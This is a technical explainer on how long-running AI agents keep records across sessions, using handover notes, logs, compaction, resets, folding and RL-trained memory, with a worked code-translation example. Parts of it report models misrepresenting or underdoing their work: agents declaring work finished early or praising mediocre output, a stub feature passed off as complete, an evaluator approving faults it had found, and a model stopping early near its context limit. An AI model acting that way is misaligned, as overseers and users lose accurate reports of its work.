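Session 0 (set-up): 0 of 240 files done.
All 612 tests pass on the original program.
Next: file 1, money/Currency.java.
```

If five tests had already failed at this point, a later session with no record of those failures might waste time looking for a mistake in its own translation.

The version history shows what changed and how to undo it. Its newest entry is the commit that adds these records:

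```
Session 0: add records and check.sh; no source files changed
```

The records also have to stay within their share of the context as they grow. Suppose the 20,000 tokens divide up as follows:

| Part of the context | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the harness | 4,000 |
| List of 240 files, at 40 tokens each | 9,600 |
| Goal, script and handover note | 400 |
| Room for decisions and failed attempts | 6,000 |
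| Total | 20,000 |

At 60 tokens an entry, there is room for 100 decisions and failed attempts, or about six a session. The file list has to be brief, because at 100 tokens an entry it would take 24,000 tokens by itself. The handover note would reach 12,000 tokens by the end if it gained 50 for every translated file, so each session replaces the previous note, and Git keeps the old ones.

### Notes, lists and databases

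Plain files are enough for a working system. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a developer can build a long-running agent in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file. He thinks most of what Google and Anthropic add in their products makes this pattern recoverable, secure and easy to monitor at scale.

Free-form notes, such as `decisions.md`, can hold information that nobody planned for. Anthropic's *Memory tool* supports such notes and lets the developer choose where to store them. Structured lists are less flexible, but software can check them and an agent can update one field without rewriting the rest.

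A database can select the relevant entries from a structured list. A query for the next 15 unfinished files, for example, would add about 600 tokens to the context, while the whole list adds 9,600. The developer has to set up the database and give the model a way to query it. For 240 entries, a small script that filters the JSON file would do the same job.

Exact queries work for fields such as `done`, but not for finding similar errors from earlier sessions. For that, some databases rank text by similarity of meaning. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue in *MEMEX(RL)* (2026) that such searches are often unreliable for long tasks, because an agent's history contains many nearly identical fragments. In the translation example, hundreds of test reports would differ only in a file name and a few lines, so a search might return the wrong one.

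### Keeping the full history in an event log

Notes and lists contain only what the agent chose to write down during a session. An append-only event log instead records every event in order. Programs can add entries to it but can't change or delete existing ones.

Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, uses this kind of log, which its engineers moved out of the container. The harness adds each event with the `emitEvent` command, so the model doesn't have to decide what to save. Another command, `getEvents`, fetches part of the log by position. It can continue from where the last reading stopped or return the events that led up to a particular action. The harness can then rearrange or shorten those events before putting them into the context.

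Anthropic chose this design because nobody can reliably predict which details later steps will need. The full log stays in storage, so the harness can discard text from the context without losing it permanently.

The separate log also helped shorten the wait at the start of a session. The model can begin as soon as the harness fetches the latest events, without waiting for the container where the agent runs its code. After Anthropic separated the harness from the container, the median wait for the first token of a response fell by about 60%.

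A complete log, however, is a poor guide to the current state of a task. In the translation example, it would grow to almost three million tokens, and a program would have to read all of it to find out which files are finished, while `files.json` records this directly. Fetching events by position works only if the agent knows roughly where to look.

### Memex and its index

Wang and colleagues' system, Memex, combines a short summary with full originals. When the context grows too large, the model saves the important parts in an external store, each under a fixed label. It then replaces the context with a summary and an index that lists each label with a description of what it refers to. The user's request and the standing instructions always stay in the context. If the model later needs the exact text of a saved part, it requests that part by label.

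To save a passage without copying it out, the model can give three short phrases from its beginning, middle and end. The software then finds the passage and stores it word for word, which avoids copying errors in program code and test results.

In one example, an agent is fixing a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. After six tool calls, its reasoning and results take up about 5,400 tokens. The agent replaces them with a summary of about 300 tokens, which lists the next steps and an index of six saved items, including the code that contains the error and a short program that reproduces it.

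Wang and colleagues also prove when such a summary can replace the full history without loss. Sinha and Mahajan's conditions require the record itself to contain everything relevant to future rewards. Memex's summary only has to point to it. If the best next action always depends on the summary and at most *B* saved items, an agent that fetches those items can do as well as one that reads everything. Let *S* be the maximum length of the summary and *L* the maximum length of an item. The text needed for one step is then at most:

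*S* + *BL*

A 300-token summary and three items of up to 1,100 tokens each total at most 3,600 tokens, however long the history becomes. The actual context can be larger because fetched items stay in it until the next compaction.

The proof doesn't guarantee that a model will write a good index. Wang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with about 30 billion weights on a harder version of the ALFWorld household tasks. Its success rate rose from 24% to 86%, and its largest working context shrank from 16,934 to 9,634 tokens. It also fetched saved items six or seven times per task, up from about once.

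These figures compare the same model before and after training, with the store available both times, so they don't measure how much the store itself helps. Some of the improvement may come from greater skill at the household tasks, which the training also rewarded. The researchers also designed the test to make the store necessary. The model could look around the room only once, and the harness cut every summary to 300 tokens, so the model had to save the names of objects and locations in the store. The clearest finding is that the model rarely used its saved records until it was trained to.

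A memory template that GitHub hosts for its Copilot assistant stores records in plain files. Each task has its own file with the full history, and an index lists every task with its status. Claude Code has a similar index, MEMORY.md.

### The work itself as a store

An agent can also learn a lot from the work itself. In the translation example, the source folder shows which files are now in Kotlin, and `check.sh` shows whether they pass their tests. This evidence needs no extra writing and is always up to date, whereas an agent can fail to update a list.

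The finished code usually doesn't show why the agent chose one approach over another, or what it tried and removed. D1, for example, would leave behind ordinary function names with no sign that anyone had considered changing them. Prabaker says a later model can reconstruct much of what happened by searching a project's files, but his prompts still ask the agent to record what it learned in JSON.

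## Running a session from the records

After the set-up session, every session starts with an empty context, so the agent has to use the records to find out what to do next. Anthropic gave its coding agents a fixed routine for this, most of which would suit any long task.

### The routine

In Anthropic's harness of November 2025, an agent worked on one feature at a time and tested it before moving on. According to AI Engineer, each session began by establishing the working directory, the folder in which commands run. ZhiKe AI, in *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, gives a sample opening in which the agent then reads the progress file, the feature list and the version history, and runs the start-up script. The full routine has eight steps:

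1. Find the place of work.
2. Read the records.
3. Test that the work is in the state the records describe.
4. Choose one unfinished item.
5. Do it.
6. Test it.
7. Record the result.
8. Save the work and the records together.

The agent then goes back to step 4 and continues until its context is nearly full or the task is finished.

The agent tests the existing work before adding anything, because otherwise it can't tell whether its own change caused a later failure. JR Academy, a coding school, recommends beginning every session with a smoke test (a quick check that the program starts and its main functions work), since new code can hide an existing fault.

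Frequent saving limits how much work a crash can destroy. In the translation example, an agent that commits after every file can lose at most 12,000 tokens of work. If it saved only at the end of a session, it could lose 180,000. The list and the translated file belong in the same commit, because a crash between two separate commits could leave a list that no longer matches the folder.

### Session 7 of the translation

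Session 7 starts when 90 of the 240 files are finished. The agent opens the handover note from session 6:

```
progress.md
Session 6: 90 of 240 files done.
All 612 tests pass.
Next: file 91, invoice/CreditNote.java.
Files 91 to 97 all call invoice/Totals.kt. Read it first.
```

The last line is in the handover note rather than the log of decisions because it matters only for the next seven files.

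The agent also reads the goal, the file list, the decisions and the failed attempts. The newest Git commit is for file 90, and nothing has changed since. The agent runs `check.sh`, and all 612 tests pass, which matches the note. If Git had shown a half-written `CreditNote.kt`, the agent could have gone back to the last commit and translated the file from the beginning.

The agent chooses file 91 and confirms that the files it depends on are done. It writes the Kotlin version, removes the Java one and runs `CreditNoteTest`. When the test passes, the agent sets `done` to true, rewrites the handover note and commits everything. It rewrites the note after every file so that the note is current even if the session stops unexpectedly.

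At file 98, the agent replaces a Java date class with a Kotlin one, and the test shows that payment reminders now fall due a day late. It restores the Java class, finishes the file and adds an entry to the log of failed attempts:

```
F9. Tried: a Kotlin date class in file 98.
    Result: reminders fell due one day late.
    Kept the Java date class.
```

The session ends after file 105, when 15 files have used up the 180,000 tokens available for work. For the last file, the agent runs the full set of tests, then leaves this note:

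```
progress.md
Session 7: 105 of 240 files done.
All 612 tests pass.
Next: file 106, payment/Refund.java.
Read F9 before changing any code that handles dates.
Bug B1 reported as ticket 4127. Do not fix it.
```

The advice about `Totals.kt` is gone, since the files that needed it are finished.

### Recording an intention before acting

The bug in that note was in the original Java program, which sometimes counted a discount twice. The agent found it while translating file 94 and filed a ticket in the company's bug tracker, following the instruction in `GOAL.md` to report unrelated bugs.

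An agent can safely translate a file twice, because the second translation replaces the first. Filing a ticket twice creates a duplicate, which is only a nuisance, but making a customer pay an invoice twice is more serious.

If the harness crashes after the agent files the ticket but before the agent records it, the next session finds no record of the ticket and may file another. Recording the ticket as filed first is no better, because if the harness crashes before the agent files the ticket, the company never hears about the bug.

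The agent can avoid both mistakes by writing one entry before the action and another after it. Databases use a similar method, called write-ahead logging, to recover from crashes.

```
actions.md
A1. About to report bug B1 (discount counted twice).
A1. Filed as ticket 4127.
```

The agent also puts the label B1 in the title of the ticket, so that a later session can search for it. What the next session should do depends on when the crash happens:

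| Time of the crash | Entries in the store | Ticket in the tracker | What the next session does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first entry | None | No | Reports the bug when it finds it again |
| Between the first entry and the ticket | Intention | No | Searches for B1, then files the ticket |
| Between the ticket and the second entry | Intention | Yes | Searches for B1, then adds the second entry |
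| After the second entry | Intention and result | Yes | Nothing |

The entries are the same in the two middle rows, so the next session can't tell from a recorded intention whether the action took place, but it knows that it has to check. If the agent has no way to check, it should ask a person before trying again. Some payment services avoid the problem by accepting a unique label with each request and ignoring any repeat with the same label.

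The agent must commit the first entry, which records its intention, before it acts. Otherwise, a later session that reverts to the last commit to discard unfinished work would also delete that entry.

The event log in Anthropic's Managed Agents records much of this automatically. If the container fails while running a command, the harness passes the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model decides whether to retry in a new container. The error doesn't show whether the command took effect, so the model still has to check before it repeats an action such as a payment.

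### When the context fills

The translation divides easily into sessions because every file takes about the same amount of work, but on most tasks the context may fill at any point. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code warns that a single debugging session can consume tens of thousands of tokens. It also says the model performs worse as its context fills and may lose track of earlier instructions, so it can help to make room well before the limit.

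A harness can make room in four main ways:

| Method | Steps | What the agent can lose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The model summarises earlier text, the harness puts the summary in its place, and the session continues | Details missing from the summary | A call that reads the text and writes the summary |
| Reset | The agent updates the records, the harness clears the context, and a new session follows the routine | Anything the agent did not record | Reading the records and testing the work again |
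| Retrieval | The agent saves passages in the store, the harness removes them from the context, and the agent fetches them when it needs them | Nothing in the store, but the agent may not fetch the right passage | A tool call for each fetch, and room for the fetched text |
| Folding | The agent does a sub-task in a separate branch and returns a short result, and the harness removes the other steps | Details of the sub-task missing from the result | An instruction and a result for each branch |

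Compaction requires the least preparation, but it may happen at a bad time. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects that a summary made only because the context is full can interrupt the agent's reasoning. In session 7, compaction halfway through file 98 might have dropped the reason the reminders were late. Anthropic points out that the agent can recover the messages that the summary replaced only if the harness has stored them.

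A reset is easiest at the end of an item, when little of the agent's reasoning is still needed. Retrieval alone does not free space in the context window, so a harness combines it with compaction or with trimming, which removes old tool results or reasoning without summarizing them.

Sun and colleagues implement folding with two tools. The agent calls `branch` with a short description of the sub-task and detailed instructions. The branch starts with all the text in the main context, so the agent doesn't have to explain the whole task again. When the sub-task is finished, the agent calls `return` with a message. The harness then removes the steps between the two calls and adds the message to the main context.

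Suppose session 7 needs to know which files handle dates. The agent might search the code and open 20 files in a branch, using 50,000 tokens, then return a 300-token list. The main context grows by little more than the list. Folding also keeps the cache usable for the text before the branch, because that text stays unchanged, whereas compaction replaces earlier text.

A harness can use several of these methods together, for example by folding searches within a session and resetting between sessions.

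### Ending work early near the limit

Compaction and resets can also affect a model's behaviour differently. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work prematurely as it neared its perceived context limit, which its engineers call "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not solve the problem, they say, because the session continued without a clean start. Resets did solve it, but they made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and lengthened waits.

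When the engineers moved to Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour largely disappeared. They removed the resets and ran the whole build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's account of Managed Agents goes further, calling the behaviour "gone" and the resets "dead weight".

Both accounts come from the developer, and neither gives a rate of early stopping for either model. They do show that a developer should retest this choice with each new model. With Opus 4.5, resets were no longer needed to prevent early stopping, but an agent still needs good records if the harness crashes or a developer wants to keep each context short.

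### The cost of reading the context again

The harness sends the whole context with every call, so long contexts are expensive. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent makes one call per file and the provider has no cache. In a single growing context, the call for file *n* reads 12,000*n* tokens. Over all 240 files, the model reads:

12,000 × (240 × 241)/2 = 347,040,000 tokens

This total leaves out the harness's instructions, which would add about one million. It is also hypothetical, because the last call would need a window of almost 2.9 million tokens.

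With 16 sessions, each call reads 20,000 tokens of instructions and records and the work on at most 15 files:

16 × [15 × 20,000 + 12,000 × (15 × 16)/2] = 27,840,000 tokens

Across the sessions, the agent therefore reads about 28 million tokens, a twelfth as many, even though it reads the records 240 times. A real agent makes several calls per file. With ten calls per file, the sessions' total rises to about 265 million and the other total to about 3.5 billion, so the ratio stays much the same.

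Compaction every 15 files would use about as many tokens as the resets if each summary were as long as the records. The 15 calls that write the summaries would add up to three million tokens.

Caching reduces both costs. MacDonald (2026), in *Prompts to Pipelines*, a set of slides on Claude Code, puts the price of reading cached text at a tenth of the normal rate for Claude Opus 4.7. If every call finds the earlier text in the cache, the agent pays the full rate only for text that is new to the context:

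| | One growing context | 16 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 347.0 million | 27.8 million |
| New text, at the full rate | 2.9 million | 3.2 million |
| Repeated text, at a tenth of the rate | 344.2 million | 24.6 million |
| Cost in full-price tokens | 37.3 million | 5.7 million |

Caching lowers the cost of the single context by almost 90% and that of the sessions by 80%. The single context then costs between six and seven times as much as the sessions, down from twelve times. These figures leave out the price of the model's output and any charge for filling the cache.

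The single context also costs more when the cache expires. If the tests after file 200 take longer than the default cache lifetime of five minutes, the next call must process about 2.4 million tokens at the full rate, compared with at most 200,000 in a session.

### Training a model to rewrite its notes

All the methods so far depend on instructions to a model trained for other purposes. Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to manage its own context. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model still has no persistent memory, but it may be better at choosing what to write down.

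*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu et al., 2025) trained a model to rewrite its notes at every turn. The model writes an internal state that combines what it has found so far with its reasoning about the next step, then sends a search query. After the result arrives, the model writes a new state, and the harness deletes the previous state, query and result. The context therefore stays almost the same size however many searches the model makes.

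The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on pairs of questions. They rewarded correct answers, not short notes. The harness deleted everything except the model's notes, so the model could earn the reward only if those notes contained what it needed.

They then tested the model on up to 16 questions at once. The table gives the average number of exactly correct answers and the largest context each system used:

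| System | Correct out of 2 | Correct out of 16 | Peak tokens, 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, full history | 0.27 | 0.17 | 4,330 |
| 7 billion, told to keep notes | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1,330 |
| 7 billion, told to keep notes, with retrieval | 0.29 | 0.73 | 1,880 |
| 14 billion weights, full history | 0.73 | 0.57 | 3,840 |
| MEM1, 7 billion weights, trained | 0.71 | 1.97 | 1,040 |

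With 16 questions, the trained model gave about five times as many correct answers as a model of the same size that had the same prompt and deletions but not the training. It also did better than a model twice its size, and its largest context was about a quarter as long as that model's.

Better notes probably explain only part of this improvement. The training also covered searching for answers, and the trained model was already far ahead with two questions, when there was little to remember. Its score of 1.97 out of 16 is still low, and barely higher than the 1.87 it got with eight questions.

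Prompting alone can also make results worse. On a simulated shopping site, GPT-4o's average score fell from 25.5 to 13.8 when the researchers gave it MEM1's prompt and deleted its earlier context. A version of MEM1 trained for the site scored 70.9.

### Resets in the middle of reasoning

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, apply resets to a model's reasoning about a single problem. In a Markov process, the next step depends only on the present state and not on how the process reached it. Their method, Delethink, makes the model's reasoning Markovian from one chunk to the next:

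1. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it has not finished, the harness clears the context.
3. The harness puts back the question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning and the most recent 4,000 or so.
4. The model continues for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the cycle repeats.

During training, the model can learn to write down whatever information it still needs near the end of each chunk, without the harness prompting it for a summary. The first chunk provides 8,000 tokens of reasoning and each later chunk adds 4,000, so with five chunks the model can reason for 24,000 tokens.

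The researchers trained a small model (1.5 billion weights) on competition mathematics. It matched or outperformed the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens in one context. A version limited to 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5 percentage points lower, so the later chunks contributed to the answers.

The saving grows with the length of the reasoning. Reasoning that is *S* times longer takes about *S*² times as much computation in one context, but only *S* times as much in chunks of fixed size. For reasoning that averages about 96,000 tokens, the researchers estimate that training takes 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 without it. (An H100-month is one Nvidia H100 processor running for one month.) Below about 32,000 tokens, however, Delethink can be slower because the server has to reprocess the carried-over text at each reset. Those tokens now follow different text, so their cached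 results are no longer valid.

Unlike MEM1, Delethink often works without training. Aghajohari and colleagues tested it on difficult science questions with two larger models, using chunks of 16,000 tokens. GPT-OSS 120B solved 161 questions with resets and 159 without. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights solved 138 either way. The latest part of an argument often contains what the next step needs, so keeping it may be enough.

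Crosswords are different because a word found early may be essential much later, and the last few thousand tokens don't necessarily include every word the model has already found. The researchers chose crosswords as a stress test, and the untrained models' results on them showed the limits of the method.

The small model also reasoned for longer with very short chunks, even before training. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that the model was less likely to stop because each fresh context made it seem that more room was left. The same explanation could account for the effect of resets on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but neither they nor Anthropic tested it.

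### Training a model to fold or retrieve

Sun and colleagues offer the clearest comparison between prompting and training, because they tested several ways of managing context on the same model, Seed-OSS, which has 36 billion weights. They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require many searches through a fixed collection of documents, and on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of bugs from real software projects. The agents that used summaries or folding could use up to ten contexts of about 32,000 tokens each.

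| Context method | Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, up to 32,000 tokens | None | 28.6% | 43.6% |
| Summaries | None | 38.6% | 48.8% |
| Folding | None | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Full history, up to 327,000 tokens | None | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Summaries | Rewards for success | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Full history, up to 327,000 tokens | Rewards for success | 54.0% | 57.4% |
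| Folding | Rewards for success | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding | Rewards for success and for good folding | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Without training, the model did best with the full history in a long context. Folding was better than cutting the history short, but only slightly better than summaries. After training that rewarded only success, folding was close to the long context on both tests. Adding rewards designed for folding produced the highest scores.

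Those additional rewards are penalties. The model loses reward if it fills more than half of its main context with work that belongs in a branch, if it goes beyond the sub-task it set for a branch, or if a tool call fails. A second model judges whether the work in a branch stayed within its instructions.

On BrowseComp-Plus, training on success alone increased the agent's average main context from about 12,200 to 22,300 tokens, and the agent finished fewer tasks within its limit. Training with the penalties shrank the main context to about 7,800 tokens and raised the share of finished tasks from 81% to 94%. MEM1 didn't need such penalties because its harness deleted old text at every turn, whereas a folding agent has to decide when to fold.

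The BrowseComp-Plus test had only 150 search questions, so each score has a standard error of about four percentage points, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also report that many apparent successes on SWE-bench reflect weak tests or solutions that leaked into training data. These problems cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on comparisons within one model. The evidence that training helps is stronger than the evidence that folding is better than a long context.

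Folding also makes training harder. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain in *FoldAct* that when a model changes how it writes summaries, it also changes the text it will use to choose later actions, so its inputs shift as it learns. Their method trains the summaries and the actions with separate signals and encourages the model to act as it would with the full context. They report stable training that runs about five times as fast.

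Memex, the system with an index of saved passages, uses reinforcement learning to teach retrieval as well as compaction. Wang and colleagues give each attempt a reward of:

*R* = *R*_task − *P*_context − *P*_repetition − *P*_format

*R*_task is the reward for completing the task, and each penalty *P* lies between 0 and 1. The context penalty increases with the number of tokens above 8,000. The repetition penalty is the share of tool calls that repeat an earlier call when nothing has changed in between. This encourages the model to fetch a saved result instead. The format penalty applies to malformed tool calls. The harness also shows the model at every step how full its context is, and lets the model choose when to compact it.

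This training raised the success rate from 24% to 86%, as described earlier. It also made the model compact less often, about three times per task instead of six or seven, so the model was evidently not just compressing its history more. The untrained model already had instructions for using the store, so a prompt alone was not enough, as with MEM1, though practice at the tasks may again account for part of the improvement.

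Another approach is to leave the main model unchanged and train a small separate network to store, select and delete memories, as in *ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On household tasks, a model with 3 billion weights succeeded 19% of the time by itself, 41% with the best retrieval system in the comparison, 55% after reinforcement learning on its own weights, and 73% with the separate network. The memories are lists of numbers rather than text, so a person can't read or correct them as they could a handover note.

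Training also requires tasks that a program can score. Zhou, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that many open-ended tasks have no clear reward, or have one that comes only much later. A developer who uses a model through an API usually can't train its weights this way. The practical options are then better instructions and a different harness, both of which Anthropic used with Sonnet 4.5.

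## How the records go wrong and how errors are caught

An agent can follow the session routine exactly and still go wrong, because each session relies on what earlier sessions wrote. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, agents on long tasks often fail because they keep the wrong information, can't find the right information, or treat outdated information as current. Such failures may be rare at any one step, but the chance of at least one grows with the number of steps.

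### How errors add up

Suppose the agent translates each of the 240 files correctly with probability 0.99, and a mistake in one file doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that it makes no mistakes at all is:

0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09

At an error rate of 1% per file, a finished program of 240 files has 2.4 faulty files on average. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent corrects them, the rate falls to 0.1% per file, and the chance of a faultless program rises to 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 79%.

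The 16 translation sessions have 15 handovers between them, and each handover can also damage the records. If the chance of damage is 2% per handover, the records survive all 15 intact with probability 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. The same check raises that probability to 0.998¹⁵, or about 97%.

| | No check | Check that catches nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All 240 files correct | 9% | 79% |
| Records intact after 15 handovers | 74% | 97% |
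| Both | 7% | 76% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete without error with probability *s* is:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If the agent handles each file with 99% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 69 files without a mistake, and at 99.9% that rises to 693 files. A small improvement in accuracy, or a good check, therefore makes much longer tasks possible.

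All these figures assume that errors are independent, but errors often have a common cause. If the handover after session 3 damages decision D2, which covers missing values, the agent can make the same mistake in any of the 195 remaining files.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether a model's errors are independent. They gave each model a list of 100 words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word and added its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But within 15 turns the best model, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts.

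Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them worse. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

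Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many agents now use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may matter less for them. However, the researchers also reviewed annotated failures from three tests of agents and found similar patterns of repeated mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These are rough estimates because the researchers judged each case by hand.

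Self-conditioning doesn't change the 9% figure if the agent is 99% accurate whenever its history is correct, because that figure counts only runs without mistakes. But a run with one mistake will tend to have more, so the average number of faulty files is higher than 2.4. The 79% figure may be too high, because an error that the check catches may stay in the context and make the next one more likely.

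When asked to recheck their earlier answers, some Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this suits only tasks in which older turns no longer matter.

A reset has a similar benefit because it removes the text of failed attempts. The log of failed attempts brings some mistakes back into the context, but they are labeled as mistakes, whereas the wrong answers in the experiment looked like ordinary answers.

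### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave the model a new context for every step of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

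Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, contained only the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new positions, which the harness passed to the next call. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, a single pass through the puzzle would contain about a thousand errors.

The researchers therefore had the model answer every step at least three times, and accepted an answer only once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of *k* votes selects the right one with probability:

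*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

The system solved the whole puzzle without an error. With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps. With *k* = 2, it would win about once in a million, leaving a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

Voting works only if separate answers don't share the same mistake. The first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially when very long or badly formatted answers were accepted. The harness therefore discarded such answers and asked again. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. In the running-total experiment, by contrast, voting helped very little, perhaps because every vote came from a model that had read the same flawed history.

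Voting would be much harder to apply to the translation. In the disk puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every step had one correct answer, and the positions of the disks fully described the state of the task. Two good translations of a file rarely match word for word, so another model would have to decide which ones count as the same. A wrong entry in `decisions.md` would also mislead every voter.

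### Work declared finished too early

An agent may stop early because much of the work already exists, because its context is nearly full, or because it overrates its own work. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents confidently praised results that a person would consider mediocre, especially in design, where no test could show they were wrong.

The usual sign is a feature that looks complete but does nothing. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 built a music program with a record button that switched on and off but recorded no sound. In the translation, a Kotlin function might return a fixed value that passes its only test, and the agent would mark the file as done.

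A separate evaluator can catch such faults. This is another agent, often using the same model, that judges the work in its own context, without seeing the reasoning that led the author to consider the work finished. The engineer also found it far easier to make an evaluator sceptical than to make an author critical of its own work. In his harness, the evaluator used the application through a browser, as a customer would, and graded its features, appearance and code. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the author received a list of faults to correct.

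The evaluator could still be lenient. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. It also tended to test only the obvious functions. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and revised its instructions. Even then, it missed faults in parts of the application it hadn't explored thoroughly. It also judged the music program's output poorly, since Claude can't hear.

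The engineer compared his harness with a single agent on the game-making program described earlier. The single agent's version looked plausible, but game characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This was only one comparison, and because the harness also had a planner, the result doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution.

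Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called outcomes, in which the developer writes criteria and a separate grader checks the agent's work against them. In Anthropic's own tests, this raised success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The agent gets three attempts by default and 20 at most, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*.

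An evaluator isn't always worth using. With Opus 4.6, the engineer found it unnecessary for tasks the model already did reliably, but it still caught faults in harder ones. In the translation, `check.sh` can do most of the checking with little compute, and an evaluator could compare the Java and Kotlin versions of files that have few tests.

### Details lost in repeated summaries

When a model summarises its own summary, it can drop details or change their meaning. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked stored memories as two models, Gemma and Qwen, repeatedly rewrote them. It counted changes in when events were said to happen and in whether they were described as planned, uncertain or real.

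| Change | Gemma, first version | Gemma, round 4 | Qwen, first version | Qwen, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the event | 8.4% | 69.7% | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Planned, uncertain or real | 15.8% | 78.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. The figures don't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the set of records and some settings also changed between rounds.

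Agents that overwrite their notes can lose warnings even faster. In *AMBER* (2026), a study of web agents, every overwriting agent still had the feedback from a rejected action in its notes after one step. After two steps, 26% of runs still had it, and after five, fewer than 1% did. These agents repeated each rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their notes.

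A repeated failure is one sign that the record has lost detail. Another is a claim that appears more certain in the record than in its source, such as a suspected cause recorded as established.

In the translation, the agent rewrites `progress.md` after every file. If it noted the problem with the Kotlin date class only there, the note would have to survive 142 more rewrites after file 98. Even with a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, the note would last to the end only 24% of the time. The agent avoids this by recording the problem in `failed.md`, where later sessions add entries without rewriting old ones. Any summary should be made from the original entries, since summarizing the previous summary would also carry over its errors.

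### Outdated facts

Keeping every entry creates a different problem when facts change. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm outdated records can do. A simulated agent had to choose a tool for each task, and a hidden rule determined which tool worked. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases of 40. The rule was stable at first, then changed slightly, then reversed, and finally returned to its earlier form.

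The researchers ran each kind of memory 50 times. They repeated the test with real data files and software tools. The table gives the success rate during the reversal:

| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files and tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Keeps every record active | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Replaces a record after a new success | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Clears all records after a failure | 0.80 | 0.77 |
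| TEPA | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When every old record was still active, the agent did worse than with no memory. Replacing records didn't help here because the agent stored only successes, so as long as it followed the old record and failed, it had nothing new to store.

TEPA gives each record a key, which identifies its subject, and counts the outcomes that support or contradict it. With *s* supporting and *f* contradicting outcomes, it estimates the chance that the record is still valid as:

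(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

It withdraws the record if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three. The check on recent outcomes matters because a record with 20 successes would need 49 failures before the overall estimate fell below 0.3. Withdrawn records go to an archive, where a person can inspect them and the system can restore them. TEPA's success rate of 0.95 means that it failed about two of the 40 tasks in the reversal, mostly just after the rule changed.

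The researchers also give a general condition for harm. Suppose an outdated record enters the context with probability ξ, the agent follows it with probability η, and current records raise the success rate by *b*. Memory is then worse than none when:

ξη > *b*

For example, if the outdated record appears half the time and the agent follows it in 60% of those cases, the current records must add more than 30 percentage points to make up for it.

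In the tool tests, a program with fixed rules chose the actions. A language model might notice the contradiction, so 0.21 isn't an estimate of how a real agent would do. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues also had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answer questions about facts that had changed. It scored 0.58 with every record active and 0.89 with TEPA, but simple replacement also scored 0.89 because the new facts were stated directly. On questions that combined several facts, TEPA scored 0.04, below the 0.08 for keeping every record active. In a test of changing user preferences, TEPA did no better overall than having no memory.

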